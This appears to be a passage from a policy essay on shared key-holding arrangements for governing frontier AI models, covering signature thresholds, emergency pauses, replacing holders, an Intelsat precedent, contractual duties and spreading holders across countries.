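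Splitting a key cannot enforce the wait, because three shares either open a file at once or never do. The servers would have to enforce it, for example by accepting either four signatures or three signatures and a log entry at least 14 days old. An attacker might keep two holders offline to trigger the lower threshold, so irreversible actions, such as publishing weights, should always require the higher one.

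Stopping a model in an emergency should require fewer key holders than starting it. Any one holder might be able to pause a service for three days, while two could extend the pause and three could make it indefinite. If each of the five holders had a 5 per cent chance per year of pausing the service without good reason, there would be a 23 per cent chance of at least one such pause in a year. Most services could tolerate losing three days every few years, but a hospital that relied on the model would need a substitute.

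An emergency power to start or change a model is more dangerous, because the party declaring the emergency may want to avoid the usual approvals. Someone else should have to confirm the emergency. The power should expire within days, and each use should appear in the public log immediately.

### Replacing a holder

Holders close down, lose their independence or stop answering requests, so the group needs a way to replace them. If the developer can choose the successors, it may eventually gain control. A developer that has the cloud operator's support needs only one friendly replacement to reach three of five. It would be safer to let the remaining holders choose, set fixed terms that end in different years, and publicly check each candidate's funding and ownership. Removing a holder should take more votes than an ordinary approval, or three holders could expel the two who keep objecting.

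Intelsat shows that even a dominant member may agree to give up power later. Its first agreement was temporary, and the United States accepted that the permanent one would probably be less favourable to it. From 1973, the permanent agreement limited the American vote to 40 per cent and began to transfer management away from an American company. MacAskill's draft similarly requires permanent arrangements within five years after AGI is developed or by 2045, whichever is sooner. But a state that controlled AGI by then might have much less reason to keep such a promise than the United States had with satellites.

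### Duties in law

Key holders need legal duties, which at first would probably come from a contract among the holders and the developer. The contract could require each holder to answer requests within a fixed time, give reasons for refusing, promptly report a stolen key share, declare conflicts of interest, and delete its share when it leaves.

The contract must also protect a holder that refuses. A developer could sue the holder over income lost to a delay, while people harmed by a dangerous model might find it hard to sue a holder that approved it. Holders would then have a financial reason to approve everything. The contract could bar claims over honest refusals and let a holder publish its reasons. Some current contracts restrict publication instead. One seen by Reuters can prevent an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and a holder bound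 by such terms might have to refuse without explaining why.

Legislation could give outside organisations a stronger position than a contract would with the company they are meant to restrain. Fortune (2026) describes a proposed American law, the FRONTIER Act, under which experts outside the companies would judge whether safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. These experts would be obvious candidates to hold key shares, but judging a framework does not give them the power to block a release.

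No contract can protect a holder from a valid government order to surrender its share. The remaining protection is to spread the holders across countries. If no country has more than two of the five, no single government can collect three shares, or lock everyone out, by issuing orders within its own borders.
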